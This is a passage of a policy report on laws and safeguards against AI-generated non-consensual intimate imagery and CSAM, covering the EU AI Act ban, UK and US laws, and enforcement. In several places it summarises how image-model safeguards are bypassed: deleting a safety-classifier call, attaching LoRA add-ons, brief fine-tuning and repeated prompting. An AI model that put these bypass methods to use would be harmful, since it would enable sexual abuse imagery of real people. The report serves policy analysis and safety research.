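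The findings drew official attention within days. France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, as Loupia reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026). In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face, and the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published her letter. According to the letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards, but had said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform.

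In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII, and it found Spaces that could. The prototype tests apps instead of checking every request, so it doesn't disprove what the company said, but it suggests that a host could find and remove the worst apps without reading every prompt.

### Closed weights without adequate guards

Keeping a model's weights private lets its owner restrict misuse, but the owner still has to put restrictions in place. In 2022, OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered its training data, checked prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later found ways to make it produce some sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII on a large scale.

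xAI also kept Grok's weights private, but it deliberately allowed the video model to produce sexual content. When Kamachee and colleagues collected their data in November 2025, Grok accounted for 12.7% of the hits on the sexual Reddit forums, and its share was higher on the non-sexual ones. By this measure, people used it for sexual content less disproportionately than they used Wan. The mass production of sexualised pictures of real people, described earlier, began on the social network X weeks later and peaked on 8 January 2026. Forum searches had given little warning, perhaps because they counted interest in a video model while the abuse came through image editing.

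The episode is also some of the best evidence that friction reduces misuse. Open models that could make such pictures, and websites built for the purpose, had existed for more than three years. Yet the number of pictures rose rapidly once people could make one with a short request on a social network they already had open. This suggests that the extra effort had been keeping people who wanted such pictures from making them.

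Some of the rise may have come from people copying one another in public or switching from other tools. "Sexualised" also covers more than nudity, so some of these pictures may not meet the definition of NCII. Neither point makes it likely that Grok just replaced abuse that would have happened anyway.

### Does one unfiltered model make later safeguards pointless?

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that a developer's safeguards achieve nothing as long as an unfiltered model is available elsewhere. According to this argument, anyone who can't get what they want from the safeguarded model can use the unfiltered one, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer would then bear the cost of filtering, and perhaps lose users as Stable Diffusion 2.0 did, without protecting anyone.

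Defenders of imperfect barriers mainly argue that people respond to inconvenience. They cite research on piracy, where determined users can always find a free copy. One study concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%, and another concluded that ranking such links lower shifted people towards legal sources.

The comparison with piracy supports action by hosts and search engines more than it supports safeguards in the weights. Removing a link affects everyone who would have clicked on it, whereas a safeguard in the weights fails for everyone once one person shares a way around it. Piracy also has a convenient legal substitute, but someone who wants a sexual picture of a particular woman without her consent has none, so they may search for longer. In addition, a rise in legal sales doesn't measure how much piracy fell.

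Kamachee and colleagues also argue that many offenders are minors with little technical skill, though they give no figure. Surveys cited by Hawkins and colleagues found that 15% of high school students in the United States had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and that 13% of teenagers in Britain had some experience of such an image. These figures don't count offenders, but they make it implausible that the abuse is confined to people who can fine-tune a diffusion model.

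Friction should stop unskilled offenders most easily, but most of them never touch the weights. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* describes websites that require only an internet connection and a single photograph, and finds them as entrenched as ever two years after the first school cases. A safeguard in the weights hinders whoever runs such a site, but that person has the skill and a commercial reason to overcome it. Putting an obstacle in front of a 15-year-old requires action against the site itself, or against the companies that host it, advertise it and process its payments.

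The developer's argument also holds only if the old unfiltered model is as good as the new one, and users evidently don't think it is. Stable Diffusion had been freely available for two years when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in August 2024, yet uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month. By December, 44% of new FLUX add-ons there targeted identifiable people. A member of the NCII group that welcomed Wan 2.1 compared it favourably with an open video model released about two months earlier. Safeguards on a new model can therefore deny abusers an improvement even though older models remain available. The benefit lasts until somebody releases an equally good model without safeguards, which has taken months in the case of video.

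How much safeguards on new models protect victims depends on whether more realistic pictures do more harm. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 programs for undressing people in photographs, built on face-swapping models that date back to 2017. The results often look fake, and some are labeled as fake, but they still humiliate the people in them and drive some of them offline. Safeguards on new models don't affect these programs. The safeguards may matter more for video and for pictures that a victim's employer or family would believe.

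Closing one source can also send people to another. In spring 2025, the United States Congress was about to pass a law against sharing NCII, and within about a week the best-known website for sexual deepfakes shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, compared the sexual deepfake sections of other forums with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same forums. The mix was chosen to estimate what would have happened without the two events. People shared and requested more deepfakes than estimated, and new contributors appeared on some forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved between sites and that the two events did not suppress it overall.

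This is stronger evidence of displacement than the Stable Diffusion counts, because it includes an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. But the law and the closure came too close together to separate their effects, and publicity about both may have attracted newcomers. The study also concerns people who already belonged to such forums or were willing to join one, and they are the users least likely to give up when a site disappears. In the Grok episode, by contrast, people only had to type a request on a social network they already used.

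## What do current laws require of models and their makers?

The law behind the study of deepfake forums concerned sharing pictures, but the European Union now also has a law against the tools that make them. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that generate NCII or CSAM. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026) added the ban to the Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57.

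An EU regulation has numbered recitals followed by binding articles, which the recitals explain. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but a recital creates no duty by itself. The clearest statement about what developers may build is in recital 12, so it is not binding by itself.

### What the EU ban covers

The regulation adds two points to Article 5(1), the AI Act's list of forbidden practices. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers CSAM as a 2011 EU directive defines it.

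Recital 12 narrows point (ba) by defining intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A tool that strips someone to their underwear is therefore outside the ban if those parts stay covered and the picture shows no sexually explicit activity. Some of the "sexualised" pictures Grok produced last winter would probably have been outside it too. Realism depends on the person's face, voice or body, so a cartoonish body takes a picture out of the ban, but an absurd background doesn't. Article 5(1b) also excludes edits to existing intimate pictures, such as a new background, if the edits neither expose more nor change the sexual activity.

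A company may sell a tool for making intimate images, because an image that would otherwise be unlawful is lawful if the person in it consents. The company then has to provide "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from that person (recital 12).

### Two ways for a provider to break the ban

The AI Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording of Article 5(1a), under which a provider breaks the ban in only two cases:

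1. The system's intended purpose is to generate or manipulate the prohibited material.
2. The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A website that advertises undressing people falls under the first case. The second covers general image tools whose owners have no such aim, and it applies only when a tool could foreseeably produce NCII and lacks adequate safeguards. An editor that could easily produce NCII is therefore lawful if its safeguards are adequate. A model with no safeguards is also lawful if nobody could foresee it producing NCII, as with the early model that could not draw people.

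The article lists "capabilities" among the features that can make an outcome foreseeable, along with design, training, architecture and user-facing functions. Capability therefore counts as evidence in the second case, but it isn't an offence.

The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "reproducible." Presumably a result that most users get within a dozen tries counts and one that appears once in a million tries doesn't. Many real systems fall in between. For example, an adversary would need about 575 tries to get sexual content from OpenAI's image service. The regulation doesn't specify whether a failure that rare, if it involved real people, would count as reproducible, or whether the safeguards would still count as reliable.

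### What recital 12 leaves developers free to build

According to recital 12, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images, video and audio. A developer may train a model on pornography and on photographs of ordinary people, even if the model can then combine them. The duty begins when the developer markets a system or puts it into service, and it concerns that system's safeguards.

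The recital lists examples of safeguards: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls, filters on prompts and content, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and procedures for acting on complaints. Only the first two stay with a model after someone downloads it. The list omits concept erasure and tamper resistance, but it is open-ended, and refusal training could be read to include erasure.

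A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. If only the first condition applied, every company would comply even if all their safeguards were equally poor. The first condition also raises the standard when one company does better. After Black Forest Labs' work on FLUX.2, for example, a regulator could reasonably ask why another open-weight developer did less.

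The second condition is harder to apply to open weights because of the words "without significant technical modification". Recital 12 requires safeguards to take account of foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around them that need no such modification. The regulation's definitions don't explain what "significant" means. Three things that people have done to image models show why this matters:

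- removing the call to Stable Diffusion's safety classifier, which leaves the weights alone;
- attaching a LoRA add-on that somebody else trained, which takes a few clicks but adds new weights;
- fine-tuning a filtered model for 16 minutes, as Creţu and colleagues did.

If significance depends on effort, all three modifications might be insignificant, and hardly any open-weight image model could comply. If it depends on how much the system changes, fine-tuning is significant and deleting one call to a filter probably isn't. The second reading fits the wording better, since "technical modification" describes what someone does to a system rather than how long it takes. The ready-made add-on is difficult to classify because attaching it takes almost no effort but gives the system abilities it lacked.

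On the second reading, the EU standard is much lower than the train-from-scratch standard that Creţu and colleagues propose for open weights. A developer could comply with a model that loses its safeguards in 16 minutes, as long as they hold against ordinary prompts, rewordings and uploaded pictures. But a removable filter like the one Stability AI shipped in 2022 would be a poor defence.

### Is a file of weights an "AI system"?

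The AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices. A developer therefore can't avoid the new ban by choosing an open licence.

Recital 12 makes one allowance for open release. When someone gets around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A developer that can't recall its published weights might have to correct the next version and stop distributing the faulty one, though the recital doesn't specify this.

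Points (ba) and (bb) apply to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. Under Recital 97 of the original Act, a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The recital also lists direct download as a way of placing a model on the market. Publishing weights can therefore place a *model* on the market, but it is less clear that it places a *system* there.

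A developer who uploads only a file of weights could argue on this basis that the ban doesn't apply. But most releases include code that runs the model, and many include a working demonstration. The text also gives some support for covering bare weights, since Recital 12 mentions open-source releases when discussing what a provider owes, and Article 5(1a) refers to a system's training and architecture, which are features of the model inside it. However, the mention of open-source releases could refer only to open-source applications. The argument that the ban covers a release is strong when the release includes running code and weaker when it contains only weights.

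European Commission guidance doesn't yet settle the matter. EU Reporter (2025) describes guidelines from July 2025 that explain "provider" and "placing on the market" for general-purpose models, including text-to-image and text-to-video models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, but those guidelines concern a different set of duties, which apply to models themselves. On the day the new ban took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies, which are open for public comment until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). The final version probably won't settle the matter either, since the Commission describes its earlier guidelines on forbidden practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

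*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommended in October that the ban also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

A hobbyist who uploads a sexual add-on for no commercial reason may not be placing anything on the market, because the Act defines that as supplying something in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A business that builds a website around the add-on plainly offers a system, and the system's purpose brings it under the first case.

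### The ban on use

Article 5(1a) also forbids a "deployer" from using a system for the purpose of making the material, whatever the system's safeguards. Under Recital 12, this ban covers a deployer who defeats the safeguards of a lawful tool, but not accidental results or the use of a poorly guarded tool for something lawful, such as editing holiday photographs.

Stanciuc's claim that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose is doubtful, because the Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A photographer who makes NCII for a client is a deployer, but a teenager who undresses a picture of a classmate at home may not be.

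That teenager may still be committing a crime, because Recital 15 leaves criminal law to apply alongside the ban. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise creating a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent and then making it accessible to the public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive doesn't require them to punish someone who creates such a picture and keeps it. Member states have until June 2027 to write the directive into national law.

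### Testing under the EU rules

Testing a model for CSAM may be a crime, as described earlier. Point (bb) makes an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law. Under the 2011 directive, an act is criminal only if someone commits it without right, so a police officer handling evidence can have a defence. Recital 13 lists red teaming and evaluation among the activities the exception can cover, if the aim is to assess whether a system complies with the ban.

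This stops the AI Act from obstructing lawful testing, but it doesn't legalise testing that was already unlawful. The defence has to exist in the law of the member state concerned, so a company that tests in several countries has to check each country's law.

Testing whether a system will produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is easier because consent removes the legal problem. A volunteer can let testers use her photograph to check whether the system will generate a nude image of her without requiring proof of her consent.

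### Fines and enforcers

For large companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, but that companies just above that size get no such relief under this ban.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million. A small company that earns €3 million a year from an undressing site could be fined at most €210,000, less than a month's income. Criminal penalties or an order to shut down may deter such a company more.

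National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Under Recitals 31 and 32, the AI Office is responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. Grok fits both descriptions because xAI builds it on its own model and offers it inside X. A national authority is responsible for a small website that runs somebody else's open-weight model. People can complain to either, and the Commission has opened an online complaint tool for systems the AI Office handles.

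The ban also applies to foreign companies that put a system on the EU market, as INHOPE, the association of hotlines that take reports of CSAM, points out in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026). INHOPE also reports that in June 2026 the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to revise the 2011 directive, and that the new version covers AI systems specifically designed or adapted to make CSAM. They still have to formally adopt the new version, and member states then have to change their criminal law.

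### The United Kingdom

The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, bans making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply anything made or adapted for creating CSAM. The offence carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

The definition includes any program and any information in electronic form, so the difference between a model and a system doesn't matter. A LoRA file trained for the purpose counts by itself, and having it on a laptop is enough to commit the offence. But the offence depends entirely on what the program or information was made or adapted for. A general image model that can produce CSAM isn't covered, however weak its safeguards. The offence has no equivalent of the EU's second case.

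In November 2025, the government proposed an addition to the bill that would let ministers authorise bodies such as AI developers and child-protection charities to test models for CSAM. The government said the scheme would also let these bodies check safeguards against NCII and extreme pornography. The proposal goes further than recital 13 because it is meant to create the legal protection rather than just leave room for it. The protection would still depend on whom ministers authorise and on what conditions.

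The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 includes an offence of creating an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or asking someone else to create one. The offence doesn't require sharing the image, so it can apply to a teenager making images at home, whom the AI Act may not cover. In December 2025, the UK government announced that it would ban nudification tools themselves.

Early in 2026 the UK government added to the Crime and Policing Bill a duty to remove reported NCII within 48 hours, and by October Shultz and colleagues described the 48-hour rule as newly enacted. Different parts of a British act often start on different dates, so the rule's enactment doesn't show that the offence on CSAM tools is in force or that anyone has received permission to test.

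### The United States

The main federal law on NCII, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. It also covers "digital forgeries", meaning software-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum prison sentence for publishing is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

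Since May 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

The Act doesn't apply to models themselves. Someone who makes a sexual picture of a colleague and shows it to nobody hasn't broken the Act, and neither has the developer whose model generated it. A site that hosts models has to remove reported pictures from its galleries, but it doesn't have to remove an add-on trained to depict a particular woman, because the add-on isn't a picture of her. Federal law on CSAM, by contrast, also covers making and possessing it.

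Some states have gone further. Under Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025, developers are expected to have reasonable safeguards. The Act is closer to the second EU case than to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and it also leaves unclear what is reasonable for a model that anyone can retrain.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, instead forbids people to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The rule is very narrow because it doesn't cover a developer who can point to any other genuine purpose. The operator of an undressing site that also offers to change hairstyles might try to argue that the site has such a purpose.

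California's Assembly Bill 621, in effect since January 2026, lets victims of deepfakes sue people who knowingly help to create or share the images. A company that supplies a service a deepfake site needs to run can also become liable if it keeps supplying it for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does.

### Early enforcement

On the morning the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited undressing websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that these sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The one site that had apparently gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

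An audit on the first day measures voluntary compliance, not how well authorities will enforce the ban. Some of those authorities are very new. Ireland's AI Office was five months old, according to NewsIreland.EU, and it has a central role because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without cameras.

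The sites' main safeguard was a checkbox or pop-up where users confirmed they had consent. This records only what the uploader claims, so it seems unlikely to satisfy recital 12, which requires a reliable way to demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture.

Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten of the sites by uploading an AI-generated photograph of a woman. None refused it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. These results are limited as evidence of a breach because the woman didn't exist, so they didn't show an identifiable person and weren't themselves prohibited. The test does show that the sites accepted a realistic photograph without effectively checking who was in it. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how the sites process uploads or a legally protected way to test them with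 real photographs that people have donated.

At least two sites sent the photograph to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. The sites' legal position is fairly clear, since they offer systems for a forbidden purpose. Alibaba's depends on the open questions above, including whether the sites had to modify the model significantly first, which cannot be determined from the label.

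The Commission first acted under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their services. Mantzarlis found that the sites also relied on Google and Cloudflare, a company that helps websites stay online, and found ads on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites.

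These intermediaries matter because a site can name a victim without hosting a manipulated image of her. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, but found manipulated images online for only eight. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. They want the ban to cover such pages because the pages' owners may neither provide nor use an AI system.

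American authorities have acted against publishers. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nude pictures of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September the Manhattan district attorney seized the domain names of 12 sites with AI-generated videos of more than 1,200 people. The sites also let users make new videos, but the legal ground for the seizure was dissemination, according to Greig's *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (2026). The district attorney declined to say whether arrests would follow. Seizing a domain name doesn't remove every trace of a site. Shultz and colleagues found that the names of 26 members of the European Parliament still appeared in search results for defunct domains.

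The table shows what triggers each duty or offence. A model's capability alone does not trigger any of them.

| Who | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Purpose, or inadequate safeguards where the material is foreseeable and reproducible | Purpose, for tools made or adapted for CSAM | Safeguards in Arkansas; purpose in Texas; nothing in the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
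| Host | No specific duty in the ban; the largest platforms must manage risks under the Digital Services Act | Removal of reported NCII within 48 hours | Removal of reported NCII within 48 hours |
| Deployer, such as a business using a model | Use for the forbidden purpose; also a provider's duties if it offers its own system | Possessing or supplying a CSAM tool | Publishing NCII; in California, knowingly helping others to make or share it |
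| Private user | Perhaps outside the ban on use; national criminal law applies | Creating or requesting NCII; possessing a CSAM tool | Publishing NCII or threatening to; making or possessing CSAM |

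## Should rules target capability or use?

A *capability rule* would go further than any of these laws by making developers liable whenever their model can produce prohibited content, however hard they had tried to prevent it. A less demanding *safeguard rule* requires the developer, or whoever runs a service, to take stated measures such as filtering the training data, or to ensure that the content takes at least a stated amount of effort to produce. The EU ban and the Arkansas act are broadly of this kind. A *use rule* places no limits on the technology and punishes only people who make or share the content, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does for sharing.

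The closest thing to a capability rule is a Minnesota law against apps and websites that let people generate sexual images of others without their consent. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 1 August, with fines of $500,000, after xAI initially failed to stop it. By early October, xAI had blocked enforcement, according to gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026). *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes it as a strict liability law, meaning a company can be liable regardless of what it knew or intended. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, is reviewing the law. Because the law covers apps and websites, it may not apply to a developer who only publishes model weights.

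### Why act before anyone misuses the model

One argument for targeting capability is that there are few developers to regulate. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which companies train open-weight models, a few sites host them, and many people modify them, build apps on them and use them. They call the developers and hosts bottlenecks. A regulator can contact this small group, but not everyone who runs a downloaded model at home.

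*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a developer can't withdraw copies of a model or monitor their use after releasing its weights. So the developer's last good chance to change what the weights can do is just before release.

Under a use rule, by contrast, punishment comes after the harm. Kamachee and colleagues cite figures from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The count covers more than synthetic images, since it includes other kinds of exploitation such as AI-written grooming guides, but it gives some idea of the caseload police would face.

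Ding and Suresh also object that rules on sharing leave victims to find the picture, report it and keep reporting the copies, which many are unwilling or unable to do. Meanwhile, the tools continue to produce new pictures. In *mapping the burden*, Harlan and Jo (2026) describe the reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

Finding the picture may be the hardest part. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist who worked on the filtering study by Creţu and colleagues, discusses this problem in DiResta, Klonick and colleagues' *Consent in the Age of AI* (2026). A woman can't report an image she doesn't know exists, and she will probably never learn of one that stays on a stranger's laptop. Researchers have also barely studied how well face recognition identifies real people in generated pictures.

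These are good reasons to act before the harm occurs, but not all of them apply to general-purpose models. Ding and Suresh are mostly concerned with programs built to undress people in photographs. Such a program needs only a photograph, so rules about blocking prompts, which assume that the user types a request, don't apply to it. They consider the technology itself malicious and think that rules written for large companies' models fail to cover it.

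Use rules also achieve more than this criticism suggests. Redmiles and her colleagues interviewed 28 people from online communities that make sexual content with AI. Three described making NCII, and several others had turned down requests for it. Moderators said the TAKE IT DOWN Act helped them justify rules against NCII to members who had come for an uncensored space. The hosting platforms' terms of service also helped, because members didn't want to lose the group. The sample is small and limited to people who were willing to talk, and the interviews don't measure how much abuse the law prevented. Still, a law about sharing seems to have influenced some people who run models on their own machines.

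### What a strict rule would forbid

A developer can't comply with a capability rule through more effort, because no known method makes an open-weight model incapable in the sense the rule requires. Redmiles said in July 2026 that none of the three model-level approaches works very well. Research on tamper resistance exists, but she considered none of it ready for deployment and knew of no platform that used it.

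How much the rule would forbid depends on what "can" means. If it covers what a model can do after fine-tuning, hardly any capable image model would pass, since even a perfectly filtered one can learn the missing concept. If it covers only the model as released, the developer has to ensure that no prompt produces the prohibited content, and the filtered models that Creţu and colleagues tested produced a harmless stand-in for such content within a dozen tries. The early model trained without any pictures of people might pass this second test. A strict rule would in effect ban the open release of models that can depict people.

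Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers against hoping for a model that does "everything but X". They compare this hope to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer", the older mistake of believing that someone could build a PC that runs every program except the harmful ones. Simple devices such as toasters can't design weapons, but they can't do much else either. Bogen and colleagues' advice supports a safeguard rule, because they think judges and regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts and fixed problems, rather than demand perfect results.

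Someone who accepts all this could still favour the ban, on the grounds that developers shouldn't release a model if they can't do so safely. Redmiles raises this as a question for society but doubts whether a ban is feasible. Kapoor and colleagues describe what would be lost: research that needs access to the weights, products that keep sensitive data on the user's own machine, competition with the largest companies, and the freedom of people outside those companies to decide what a model should do. Even Kamachee and colleagues, who make the fullest case for targeting developers, don't call for a ban, because they think powerful open-weight models are probably inevitable and developers can greatly reduce the harm without a ban.

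Kapoor and colleagues also ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what already existed. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. They judged the added risk of NCII considerable, because people could fine-tune the models to depict particular victims and pass the results to non-experts. They thought it generally infeasible to stop general models from spreading, since many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, but they called a crackdown on models tailored to NCII "feasible and warranted".

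Kapoor and colleagues' position is closer to that of Kamachee and colleagues than it looks, because Kapoor's group was mostly discussing models already in circulation, which no new rule can recall. Kamachee's group wants better safeguards on future models, based on the evidence about friction discussed earlier.

Consumer and human rights groups have also worried about how a ban would affect open release. While the EU was drafting its ban, BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, warned that it might affect the legality of open-source general-purpose models. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, supported the ban on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, but wanted it limited to systems without adequate safeguards. If a third party removes the safeguards, they would hold that party liable, not the original developer. AlgorithmWatch's *How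 to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* likewise argues against treating every image generator as suspect.

Moving liability to whoever removed the safeguard is a problem because that person is often anonymous. A developer could add a token safeguard, wait for a stranger to remove it, and owe nothing. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann partly answer this by protecting a system only if people need "considerable effort" to bypass it, and sixteen minutes of fine-tuning would hardly meet that standard. Their brief is less consistent elsewhere, since they accept that nobody can guarantee that safeguards will hold but also demand that models "ensure" the prevention of non-consensual sexual content.

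### The same picture, with and without consent

Better engineering won't let developers remove only the ability to make NCII, because two identical nude pictures of the same woman can differ in legality if she agreed to one and not to the other. To make a model incapable of producing NCII, a developer has to remove its ability to generate either sexual images of adults or the likenesses of real people, and both have lawful uses. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, noting that the abilities behind consensual and non-consensual images are the same or nearly so, and that some countries would probably protect consensual "nudification" as speech.

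CSAM differs from NCII because a child's consent is irrelevant, so no version of the finished image is lawful. A rule against a model's ability to make photorealistic CSAM is therefore easier to defend in principle than a similar rule for NCII, though no easier to comply with. The rule can still affect lawful images if developers suppress the concepts a model combines to make CSAM, as when a filter for children also distorts images of mothers and playgrounds.

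The dispute over Minnesota's law shows what civil libertarians fear. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) warns that the ban could reach satire and people's edited pictures of themselves. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) has no sympathy for Musk or the technology, but considers the law very badly drafted and the constitutional challenge a good one. Better drafting could fix part of this. A legislature can write an exception for people who edit their own photographs, and a service can try to check that the user is the person pictured, but nobody can write that exception into a model's weights.

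Redmiles also worries that when companies respond to regulation by prohibiting sexual content in general, the people who make it move to parts of the internet where nobody can supervise them. She would prefer rules about NCII specifically.

Supporters of filtering can reply that limiting a tool doesn't ban speech. An artist whose model won't draw nudes can use another model, a camera or a pencil. This reply is reasonable when a safeguard rule leaves several tools available, but it is weaker as a defense of a strict capability rule, which would remove all the open models at once and leave a few companies to decide what their customers may depict.

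### Five cases

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that efforts against AI-made NCII lack a shared understanding of the technologies they target. Arguments about "capability" and "use" are similarly vague, so it helps to identify whom a rule targeting each would cover.

| Case | Capability rule | Safeguard rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered base model | Catches the developer despite the filtering | Clears the developer if filtering is enough; catches them if the model must also resist fine-tuning | Misses the developer |
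| Unfiltered general model with removable filters | Catches the developer | Catches the developer only if removable filters don't count | Misses the developer |
| Small add-on specialised for abuse | Catches the maker, if anyone can identify them | Catches the maker, and the host if hosts have duties | Misses the maker unless they also made or shared pictures |
| Hosted undressing service | Catches the operator, and perhaps the developer of the underlying model | Catches the operator | Catches customers; catches the operator only if the law covers helping |
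| Private user | Misses the user | Misses the user, unless removing a safeguard is an offence | Catches anyone who shares; catches someone who only makes pictures if the law covers making and somebody finds out |

A capability rule makes the developers of the two base models equally liable because both models can produce the content. It doesn't matter that one developer paid for filtering and perhaps lost users over it, while the other shipped a check that anyone could delete. A developer who would break the law with or without a filter has no legal reason to pay for one.

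A safeguard rule can distinguish durable safeguards from removable ones, but only if it specifies which must survive a download. In 2022, Stable Diffusion would have satisfied a rule that merely required "a content filter." Bogen and colleagues point out that whoever builds a product on open weights has to add the safeguards outside the model. It would make sense to hold the developer responsible for the weights and the operator responsible for prompts, outputs and complaints. The developer's duties could include following Thorn's advice to keep pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual material. Kapoor and colleagues found no settled division of responsibility for safeguards, and they recommend that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others.

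A capability rule is hard to apply to the specialised add-on, because the add-on can't draw anything until someone attaches it to a base model. If the rule covers the combination, it applies to the add-on's maker but arguably also to the innocent developer of the base model. A narrower rule would depend on what the maker built the add-on for. Kapoor and colleagues take this approach in supporting a crackdown on tailored models, and Redmiles also wants action against purpose-built tools and the people who profit from them.

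Somebody still has to recognise such an add-on. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often appear in the names of models made for this abuse. They found more than 29,000 models, but cautioned that a word in a name doesn't show what a model is for. A host that deleted all of them would also remove many that were made for other purposes, and the makers of the rest would choose less obvious names. Redmiles considers identifying purpose-built tools one of the most important research problems in the area.

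The undressing service is the easiest case, since its operator controls the model and the website and usually takes the money. The operator also can't plausibly claim to be surprised by sexual requests, since most of the requests to AI Forensics' decoy image editor were sexual even though, as Moon reports, the group hadn't labelled it for adult content. However, closed sites reappear, which is why Redmiles thinks regulation would do the most good if it addressed how the business makes money.

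Only a rule against prohibited use clearly covers private users, and those who keep the images to themselves will seldom be caught. An offence of removing safeguards, similar to the one AlgorithmWatch proposes for businesses, would apply to private users before they make anything. But removing safeguards would be just as hard to detect, and the offence could also criminalise legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that needed a model without safety filters because it simulated people's online behaviour, including abuse. The offence would need an exception for research or a requirement of abusive intent.

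### A rule set by difficulty

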